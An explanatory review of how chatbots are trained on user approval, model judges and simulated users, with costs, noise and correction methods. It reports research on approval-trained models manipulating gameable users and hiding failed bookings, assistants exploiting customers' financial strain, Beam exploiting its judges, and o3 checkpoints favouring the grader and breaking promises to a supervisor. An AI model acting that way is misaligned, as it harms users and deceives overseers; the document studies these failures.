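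In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. Although the filter had access to the error message and was instructed to treat hiding errors as deception, a discouraging remark about the weather in New York does not look like a lie. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on borderline ones that passed.

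Standard tests for sycophancy mostly failed to detect the change. One measures whether the model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests a wrong one. Another measures whether it praises a poem or a mathematical solution more when the user claims to have written it. Training often had no effect on these scores, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

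The harmful habits carried over to new topics and sometimes to other settings. A model trained to give bad advice on actions, for example, also lied consistently about bookings. Tests can still miss these habits if they don't include the kind of user who triggers them. A poetry test wouldn't expose a model that misbehaves only with gullible gamblers. Testing on conversations like those used in training would work better, but only the developer has them.

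Reading the model's reasoning might also help. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private space for notes, its reasoning almost never led it to avoid giving harmful advice. The notes usually described the advice as being for the user's own good, and often showed that the model was willing to manipulate the user to that end.

### Is a small minority enough?

The main objection to these experiments is that the users were simulated and some of the situations were contrived. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took up a risky habit always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues concede this but reply that they wanted to show that manipulation could emerge, not to measure how often it does. They add that a small minority of susceptible users is enough for it to emerge, so the objection holds only if hardly any real users reward harmful responses. An experiment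 with real users would have been expensive, and hard to justify ethically because some of the conversations were about addiction and violence.

The reply supports the claim that harm is possible well, but it is less convincing as a forecast. A real minority would also have to leave ratings consistent enough for the model to learn from, whereas the simulated users rated every conversation and always reacted in character. The favourite-colour experiment also had equal numbers of gameable and independent users, so it does not show that such a faint clue would be enough to find gameable users if they made up only 2% of the total.

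Recognising vulnerable people is probably not the main obstacle. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant with a hidden sales goal. Twelve of them used customers' distress or financial strain to push it. One customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. An assistant told to promote the voucher recommended it "considering how tight things are right now". The cause was an instruction rather than training on approval, but one sentence from the customer was enough for the model to exploit their financial strain. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's goal, so capable models do not inevitably behave this way.

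### Later tests

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four settings, all but bookings, with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Models again learned to exploit them, but the extent varied by model and setting. In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In advice on actions and politics, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72).

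Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of the difference to the chatbot's role. When they told the model in the advice setting that it was a therapist, larger models were no longer clearly worse than smaller ones. But they resembled the larger models in the therapy-talk setting only when the users' writing style also no longer showed who wanted validation. Larger models seem to be better both at heeding an explicit reason for caution and at noticing hints that a user wants validation.

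The training method probably mattered too. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated conversations from a large batch, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to each message and rewarded the better ones, which mostly reinforces what the model already does fairly often. With this method, safety training can protect a model by making harmful replies too rare to reinforce. In therapy conversations, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

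Some models in therapy conversations reached high ratings by safer means, including asking the user questions. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, that any model trained on approval ends up manipulating people. But a developer could not easily have told in advance which models were safe. Three of the Qwen models showed no exploitation at the start of training, and one of them later became worse than two smaller models.

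El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar pattern outside personal advice. They trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and harmful content increased in nine out of ten cases. One model's social media posts became more popular while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the one exception, the other model's posts became more popular while disinformation fell.

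El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Real people therefore shared the simulated customers' preference to some extent. But misrepresentation had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6% of that model's descriptions, too little to explain the preference, so most of the gain must have come from better or more appealing writing.

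The most direct evidence from real users comes from Meta's test of training on heart reactions. The version trained with the larger weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye for no reason, and one user who typed gibberish received repeated warm farewells. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

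A misplaced goodbye is much less serious than helping someone steal medicine, and Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated susceptible users differently. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness. That would probably prevent the misplaced goodbyes, which annotators can recognise as unhelpful. It would be less effective against a false claim that a booking had gone through, unless the annotators could see the error message.

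## The case for feedback written by models

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. A developer can easily show it the error message, and it can read the whole log of every conversation, usually for less than a cent each. Supporters of model-written feedback want these judges to supply most of the reward and people to write the standards the judges apply.

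Speed is one attraction of feedback written by models. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The people needed one to two hours for 100 examples and could work about eight hours a day. A model takes seconds to minutes per example and can run overnight.

Human annotators also often disagree with each other. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers to label whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The crowdworkers' agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model does not get tired or bored, and it can relabel everything cheaply if the developer rewrites the instructions. Using a model also spares people from reading abuse.

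Models can also handle very long texts. Reflection AI's Beam, a large model released in November 2026, answered 67% of the questions correctly on LongBench-v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 50.1% for human experts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

Model judges should also appeal to critics of user approval, because a developer can write a rule that responses must not flatter people or hide failures, and have a judge check every response against it. A user with a gambling habit may also reward a model for encouraging it, whereas a judge is reading someone else's conversation and has no such habit.

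### From principles to a reward

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first well-documented, large-scale use of this idea. As Lambert describes it, people wrote a list of principles, and a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using one principle after another. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the final versions. A model also used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replaced those of annotators in training a reward model.

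Suppose a tenant asks whether he can withhold rent because his boiler is broken. Response A is "Yes", and response B is "It depends on where you live". The judge receives the question, both responses and a principle such as "Is the answer truthful?", and picks the better response. Developers used to calculate the label from the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" as its next word. If these were 0.20 and 0.60, B's share would be 0.60 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.75. Judges now more often write out their reasoning before choosing.

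Judges may favour whichever response comes first, so a developer can ask again with the order reversed. If B's share is now 0.85, the average is 0.80. The developer uses this average, q, to train a Bradley-Terry reward model with the penalty:

−q · log P − (1 − q) · log(1 − P)

Here P is the probability the reward model assigns to B being better. The penalty is smallest when P equals q, which happens when B's score is log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 higher than A's. The reward model would learn the same gap from 100 people if 80 of them chose B. The rest of the training is also unchanged, which is why developers could replace human labels with model labels so easily.

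Since late 2024, developers have also heavily used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric includes hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts from different cultures, and softer principles, such as using engaging language. Another model usually writes the rubrics.

Some of Beam's training prompts had about 22 criteria each, and a response earned a reward of 1 only if it met all of them. Reflection AI found that this worked better than giving partial credit. This scoring requires a very reliable judge. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a response on each criterion, a response that meets every criterion will miss its reward about 20% of the time (1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.20).

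### What a label costs

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from a leading model costs less than one cent. Labels for simple tasks cost less from either source. Hakimi and colleagues paid 8.3 cents per human label on TikTok comments and about a tenth of a cent per label from GPT-5.2.

Advertised prices can be misleading because developers also pay for work they throw away. In the pronoun study, crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but $93.33 per 100 usable examples after the researchers discarded the labels of unreliable workers. Local students cost less than that, at $68.75.

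Experts cost much more. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, collected 3,069 judgements of legal work from practising lawyers and estimated the value of their time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. They assumed rates of $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for those from a data company, but many of the lawyers worked for free.

| Who labels what | Price per label | Price of 100,000 labels |
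|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, short comments | $0.001 | about $108 |
| Leading model, pairs of responses | under $0.01 | under $1,000 |
| Crowdworkers, short comments | $0.083 | $8,300 |
| Crowdworkers, pronouns (usable labels only) | $0.93 | about $93,000 |
| Annotators, pairs of responses | $1 to over $10 | $100,000 to over $1 million |
| Lawyers, legal work | about $16 | about $1.6 million |

For 100,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, human annotators cost at least a hundred times as much as a model. The difference is large enough to change how developers train models. At a cent per response, a model could directly score all five million responses in Meta's run with heart reactions for $50,000. Annotators would charge at least $5 million and could not score them fast enough.

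The form of the question also affects the cost. About half of the lawyers' judgements were rubric scores, and the rest were choices between two documents. Yang and colleagues had made the documents at three levels of quality, so they knew the right order. Choices recovered that order far better than rubric scores did (average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15) and took less than half the time. The same was true of model judges. This weakens the case for rubric-based training, though a rubric can be applied to any number of responses without a second document for comparison.

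*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a way to check whether a model's cheap labels are good enough to use when a developer can afford only one expert. The expert, the model and some non-experts all label the same subset of the items. If the model matches the expert more closely than the non-experts do, by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance, the developer has good reason to let the model label the rest.

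### Training on each kind of label

In early comparisons, researchers including Lee and colleagues at Google in 2023 presented model labels as a full replacement for human labels. Lambert notes that the results looked best when researchers tested only chat. He thinks later results are more mixed.

Hakimi and colleagues carefully compared human and model labels on a narrow task, detecting hostility to immigrants. They trained small classifiers on either 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, or 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28. The classifiers trained on model labels did better when tested on comments that several people had labeled.

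This advantage depended on how the researchers asked the question and which model they used. They had GPT-5.2 answer first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The advantage disappeared when they asked for a single overall verdict instead. Crowdworkers had also agreed very little (0.175) in a pilot with a single question. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, only matched human ones, and the model tended to mark comments about border control and economic competition as hostile. The researchers needed the human test set to find out which version to trust.

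*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels with GPT-4o's labels for training language models. People had already labeled the pairs of responses in two datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4o labeled the same pairs. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from, as judged by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

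| Labels used in training | Assistant conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% from people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels and GPT-4o's labels gave similar results for summaries, but for conversations only training on the human labels produced an improvement. The version trained on GPT-4o's labels came last even though the judge, Claude, was also a model, so any preferences Claude shares with GPT-4o probably didn't help it much. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and a current one would very likely label the conversations better.

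Most developers use a mixture of human and model feedback. Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI, and NVIDIA has trained several of its Nemotron models on both human preferences and model feedback. Lambert recommends model feedback to anyone starting out, but expects larger projects to add human data eventually. Companies often regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors, which suggests that one-cent labels from models are not just as good.

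### How Reflection AI used its judges

A reward that comes entirely from models can still depend on a lot of human work, as Beam's training shows. To make Beam more helpful in conversation, Reflection AI had a judge model compare each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model. The judge considered nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly worse to strongly better. Reflection AI converted these verdicts to a reward between 0 and 1.

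Reflection AI designed the training to offset some of the judge's faults. For any given prompt, Beam's answer always appeared in the same position. The training method compares Beam's answers to a prompt with one another, so a bonus for coming first would go to all of them and cancel out. The judge's preference for long answers didn't cancel out, because answers to the same prompt vary in length, so Reflection AI had to subtract a penalty for length.

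Every two weeks, five human annotators labeled each pair of fresh answers to 200–300 prompts. Reflection AI averaged the labels from the three who agreed most and used the results to adjust the judges. If each prompt supplied one pair, a round would require at most 1,500 labels, which would cost between $1,500 and $15,000 at Lambert's prices.

At first, annotators cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the request, but as Beam improved, they put more weight on whether it stayed focused. A judge adjusted only to the early labels would probably have kept rewarding thoroughness after it mattered less to annotators.

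Reflection AI also used model judges to correct a habit Beam had picked up from simulated users. In some training tasks, a simulated customer left out necessary information at the start, so Beam had to ask for it. Beam then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, much as Cursor's Composer had. The company added one grader that penalised unnecessary content and another that penalised withholding an answer.

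It weighted each penalty by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that people agree with. For example, if people agreed with 90 of 100 flags for needless questions but only 60 of 100 for unwarranted refusals, the penalty for needless questions would count for more. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable grader, but precision does not measure how many faults the grader misses. A grader that flags only the most obvious fault in every fifty could still get a high weight.

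In the first version of this training, Beam's scores rose early, then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model. In the second, its scores stopped improving. The final version used stronger judges, better comparison answers and fixes for the known exploits, and scores rose throughout. The judges' predicted win rate for Beam against a rival model, GLM-5.2, was 56.5%, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons. The close match is impressive, but an overall win rate can be right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

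### What model judges get wrong

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and model labels are the reverse. This weakens the price argument for model labels, because buying more of them does not reduce a bias they share.

Judges are known to be biased by the length and position of responses, and they also tend to prefer their own writing to that of other models. This preference matters especially in training because developers often use related models as judge and policy, so a policy could gain reward by sounding like the judge. Some researchers have built models specially for judging, but developers rarely report using them. Lambert considers them generally unnecessary because the leading models already have extensive training as judges.

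Long inputs remain difficult for judges despite Beam's test score. Reflection AI found that judges became less reliable as the text they had to check grew longer. For some tasks it therefore generated documents from a database, so that a program could look up the right answer without a judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges can also miss a correction that a user has prompted.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

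Many developers also train agents with models playing the users, much as Williams and colleagues did in their manipulation experiments.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can stand in for individual users. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each person in the same experiment, based on their background, their values and what they had said they wanted from an AI system.

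As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users, and the strength of their preferences matched closely (a correlation of 0.98). But they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o reached only 40% when it read the person's actual conversations. Even people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite only 69% of the time.

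Simulated users may therefore be good enough for choosing between two finished models. Training is more demanding, because the reward has to be right about particular responses to particular people. Errors that cancel out across 530 people still make the reward wrong for a person who wanted a different answer.

Position had a very large effect on the simulated users' rankings. They ranked the model in the first position as the best in 45% of trials and the model in the last position as the best in 7%. For real users, the figure was between 23% and 29% for every position.

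Simulated and human users were both more likely to rank longer and more sycophantic responses first, and to about the same degree. Replacing human users with simulated ones may therefore do little to avoid rewarding flattery.

Conversations with simulated users also differed from those with real people. Graders scored the simulated users' messages at 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for real people's, and at 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3. Simulated users tended to discuss universal basic income and remote work, while real users also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. With real people, flattery from either side led to more from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. An experiment with simulated users could therefore miss how flattery builds up over a real conversation.

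Better simulators than GPT-4o were available, but a newer model is not necessarily a better one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. All played airline or shop customers dealing with the same AI agent. On an index of how closely behaviour and ratings resembled those of real people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users. Four models made specially to simulate users scored between 47 and 67.

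The simulators tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else, whereas people complained. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. The human customers were paid to play a part, so they may have been calmer than someone whose own flight had been cancelled, and the real gap could be wider.

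*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were and hard ones look harder. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. These findings support Cursor's argument for training on real users, and suggest that an agent trained with simulated users will work best for people who write like a language model.

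### Sending the hard cases to people

If models label most pairs correctly, a developer can save money by asking people only about the pairs the models get wrong. Those pairs are hard to identify. Xu and colleagues found them by looking for labels that did not fit the general pattern.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. For each pair, the researchers then subtract the reward model's score for the rejected response from its score for the preferred one. A large positive gap means the label agrees with what the reward model learned from the other labels. A gap near zero or below means the label is doubtful. If GPT-4o preferred a response that the reward model scores far lower, the label is probably a mistake, and the researchers reverse it. They send the less extreme doubtful pairs to people.

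The next reward model is trained on the human labels and on the model labels with the largest gaps. The researchers typically included each human label four times so that the far more numerous model labels did not outweigh it. They then repeated the process. When they neither repeated the human labels nor filtered out doubtful labels, five rounds of human labels made almost no difference.

When people labeled 6% of the assistant conversations, the reward model agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. For the summaries, labeling 7% raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. On the conversations, each human label added about 16 times as much accuracy when the researchers chose the pairs deliberately as when they picked them at random. Repeating the process with no human labels left accuracy at about 75%.

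For 100,000 pairs, sending 6% to people at $1 each would cost $6,000, plus up to $1,000 for the model labels, compared with $100,000 for having people label every pair. At $10 per human label, the totals would be up to $61,000 and $1 million. Models trained on the mixed labels did slightly better than those trained only on human labels, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy pairs.

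This method is good at finding a judge's occasional mistakes, but it could miss consistent ones. If GPT-4o always chose the longer answer, the reward model would learn to do the same. Those labels would have large gaps and look trustworthy, so nobody would check them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by showing people a sample of the most confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. That would reveal a judge that was labeling by the wrong criteria, but perhaps not one with a moderate bias toward longer answers.

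*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by starting from human labels. Annotators carefully check a small set of pairs. They may use search engines and language models but must make the final decision themselves. The reward model's errors on this set then determine which new pairs language-model judges will label.

Let p be the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotators' choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the researchers look up eight similar unlabeled pairs. Otherwise they look up 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.6 leads to four new pairs and a p of 0.9 to one. Model judges label the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. A consistent bias in the judges can show up as disagreement with people, provided that the human-labeled set includes the kind of case where the bias matters.

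After eight rounds, Liu and colleagues used the reward model to help sort tens of millions more pairs without further human labels, and kept 26 million in total. One resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven tests, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. A small amount of careful human work can therefore help produce a strong reward model.

### Learning to please the grader

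A policy trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to infer what the judge rewards and produce that. Beam did this when Reflection AI tried to teach it to admit when it did not know something. The original reward had five levels, from confident and correct to confident and wrong, with hedged answers in between. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. Reflection AI changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, careful phrasing earns nothing extra, and a model that maximises the reward should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

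It is usually hard to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader, because a model trying to help and one trying to get a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents included articles, training manuals and an account of a staff meeting at which OpenAI's leadership committed to double quotation marks. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model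 was following the grader over the user.

Both beliefs were necessary, because a model that had learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably have inferred that users shared it. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

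Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that contained no safety training. Later versions sided more strongly with the grader, on average across 14 programming tests. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the conflict did not involve the grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leadership.

Another test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the job. When it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the two preferences reversed, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any of the invented documents, so it was probably acting as if finishing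 was what counted.

The same method showed that the grader's preference influenced models much more when they had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted the coding style of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a version trained to cheat by 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

These results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. Most of the tests were about programming, and some showed only a small or uncertain increase. The study is still good evidence that this kind of training can make a model give more weight to its grader, and the effect appeared in a real training run at a leading company.

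The study used an automated grader, but the argument applies to any source of reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on guesses about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and about graders in programming tasks. If judges replace users, the policy learns to please the judges instead.

When a single model replaces users as the judge, the policy can't gain reward by singling out gullible users, and developers can test the judge, show it hidden logs and replace it when it fails. But a trick that fools the judge will work in every conversation, and the judge will get no later evidence of the deception, whereas a user who is falsely told that her flight is booked will find out at the airport.

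## Do the errors in user ratings average out?

Averaging more ratings reduces noise, and users provide ratings for free. A company with millions of users is therefore in a good position if human labels are high in noise and low in bias, according to Lambert's rule of thumb. But users may make different mistakes from annotators, and some kinds of mistake remain however many ratings are averaged.

### Random flips

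In the most favourable case, mistakes are like coin tosses. Suppose each person who compares answers A and B has a real preference, but with probability ε their vote comes out reversed, perhaps because they misread an answer or hit the wrong button. If a share p of people really prefer A, its share of the votes will be:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A's lead over B is therefore its true lead, 2p − 1, multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If ε is below one half, the answer that more people prefer still gets more votes.

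When 30% of votes flip (ε = 0.3), a true split of 70 to 30 shows up as 58 to 42, so a lead of 40 percentage points shrinks to 16. To measure the smaller lead equally well, the developer needs to reduce the random scatter to 0.4 times its original size. Scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so this takes about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many votes. In general, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, which is about 1.6 times when 10% of votes flip and 25 times when 40% do. At 50%, the votes contain no information, so collecting more doesn't help.

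Collecting 6.25 times as much data would be expensive at a dollar or more per label, but a busy product may get that many votes for free. Pooled preferences can also be very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare chatbot answers that placed advertisements in different ways, then split the votes into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly (a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1), which shows that most of the noise had averaged out. Any bias would have been present in both halves, so the match is no evidence against it.

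### Training on flipped votes

Randomly flipped votes don't change the ranking of answers, but they shrink the gaps between their scores. In the wine-stain example, 73% of people prefer answer A, and the reward model should learn a gap of 1. If 30% of votes flip, A gets only 59% of the votes and the model learns a gap of 0.37. Developers usually add this reward to others, such as one for safety, so the smaller gap would make users' preferences count for less than intended.

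Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out how to undo this during training. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same correction works for reward models. Let L be the training penalty for a vote as recorded and L′ the penalty for the reverse vote. The aim is to find weights u and v such that uL + vL′, averaged over random flips, equals the penalty for the person's true preference. The recorded vote is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the weights must satisfy:

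(1 − ε)u + εv = 1

εu + (1 − ε)v = 0

The top equation makes the true penalty count exactly once on average, and the bottom one cancels the penalty for the wrong vote. Solving them gives the corrected penalty:

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.3, this is 1.75L − 0.75L′. For someone who prefers A in the wine example, the true penalty is 0.31 and the penalty for the opposite vote is 1.31. A correct vote now gives a penalty of −0.44, and a flipped vote gives 2.06. The average, 0.7 × (−0.44) + 0.3 × 2.06, is 0.31, the same as if no votes had flipped. But the penalty varies more from vote to vote than before, so the method still needs extra data.

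Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 comparisons and reversed each with a probability of 40%. The reviews scored 0.99 for positivity with the correction, the same as with clean data, and 0.88 without it. Because the researchers generated the errors themselves, the experiment is a good test of the mathematics but weak evidence about real users.

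The developer also has to know ε and can't work it out from the votes. If A gets 58% of the votes, perhaps 70% of people prefer it and 30% of votes were flipped, or perhaps 58% prefer it and none were flipped. A developer who assumed a flip rate of 40% when it was really 30% would conclude that 90% of people prefer A. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best, which requires a trusted way to judge the results.

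### When mistakes lean one way

When users tend to favor the worse answer, collecting more ratings makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Suppose users approve of an honest answer 60% of the time and a flattering one 70% of the time, although the honest answer is better. With 20 ratings of each, the flattering answer scores higher about 70% of the time. With 100 of each, it scores higher about 92% of the time, and with 1,000, almost always.

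The correction for random flips makes this worse. With ε = 0.2, it raises 60% to 67% and 70% to 83%, so the flattering answer's lead grows from 10 points to 17.

The correction fails because it assumes that every answer has the same chance of a mistaken rating. Suppose users who had checked the facts would approve of the honest answer 80% of the time and the flattering one 40% of the time. Then a quarter of the users who should have approved of the honest answer rejected it (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60), while half of those who should have rejected the flattering answer approved of it (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70), and no single ε can describe both errors.

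Comparisons have the same problem. If all users would choose the honest answer after checking, but 55% choose the flattering one without checking, the flip rate ε for that pair is 0.55. The factor 1 − 2ε is then negative, and the majority vote favors the wrong answer. The average flip rate over the whole dataset could still be 20%, which looks harmless.

*WildReward* (2026) reports that users in real conversations often react negatively when a model refuses a sensitive request, even if the refusal is correct. The researchers treat these reactions as noise to remove from their data, but the reactions all penalize refusing, so collecting more of them would not average out the error.

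Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that the damage also depends on which votes are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left most of the reward signal intact, while reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people are least consistent about close pairs. But Wu reversed all the votes in that group, whereas people who can't decide between two answers probably vote more or less at random. Random votes would leave the reward model unable to rank close pairs, but wouldn't train it to prefer the worse answer.

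### How consistent are people?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They were paid but were otherwise similar to ordinary users. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time.

Repeat ratings like these give an estimate of ε. Two votes match if both are right or both have flipped, so they match with probability a = (1 − ε)² + ε². Rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1, so the noise multiplies the amount of data needed by 1/(2a − 1).

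| Preference at first | Same choice after three days | Implied flip rate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% | 5.8 times |
| "Much better" | 73.9% | 15% | 2.1 times |
| All | 68.0% | 20% | 2.8 times |

These are rough figures from very few people, but a developer with a popular product could easily afford such costs. The calculation assumes that a person's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, so someone who falls for the same flattering answer twice counts as perfectly consistent.

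*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines repeated ratings in PRISM, the survey that PRISM-X followed up. One person had scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, presumably because there was nothing to have an opinion about. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, the two scores differed by 15 points or more. The median rater's scores differed by that much on 56% of their own pairs. The two figures can differ because people with many pairs count for more in the first.

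Inconsistencies like these would average out if they went in both directions equally. But in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the more consistent raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If those raters had only added noise, removing them should have left the average about the same. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone who gave every request a score of 100 would also be perfectly consistent.

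Disagreement between people is often mild. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement was 0.47 out of 1. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, agreement averaged 0.68 on a similar scale.

Asking people to explain their votes may not help separate good votes from bad ones. Wu had 50 people choose between two answers, then sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it and asked for their reasons. They missed 91% of the swaps. One person had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

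### Star ratings of translations

An early attempt to train on real users' ratings went badly. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied eBay's Spanish site, where shoppers could rate machine translations of English product titles from one to five stars. The dataset contained 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles.

Three bilingual experts also rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average scores had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts barely agreed with one another either (0.12). Shoppers gave the translated title of some bean seeds one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that shoppers might have been rating the product, its photo or how their purchase had gone.

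Training directly on the star ratings did not improve the translations, and shuffling the ratings randomly among the titles gave the same result. A reward model trained on the ratings predicted higher scores for some of the new translations, but it greatly overrated ones with serious errors. The titles had only about two ratings each, so heavy noise could explain much of the failure. But if shoppers were rating the product instead of the translation of its title, even a thousand ratings per title would have measured the quality of the product.

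Shoppers' behaviour was more useful. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the search into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the researchers rewarded the translation model for using words from the shopper's search. One shopper searched for a bicycle "candado", or padlock, but the translated title used "cerradura", a word for a door lock.

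Training on these searches and clicks raised the share of search words that appeared in the titles from 46% to 68%. It also raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, from 28.4 to 34.5. Most of the BLEU gain came from practice on product titles, since training on the same titles without the reward reached 34.4. The reward itself mainly taught the model shoppers' vocabulary, since only 63% of search words appeared without it.

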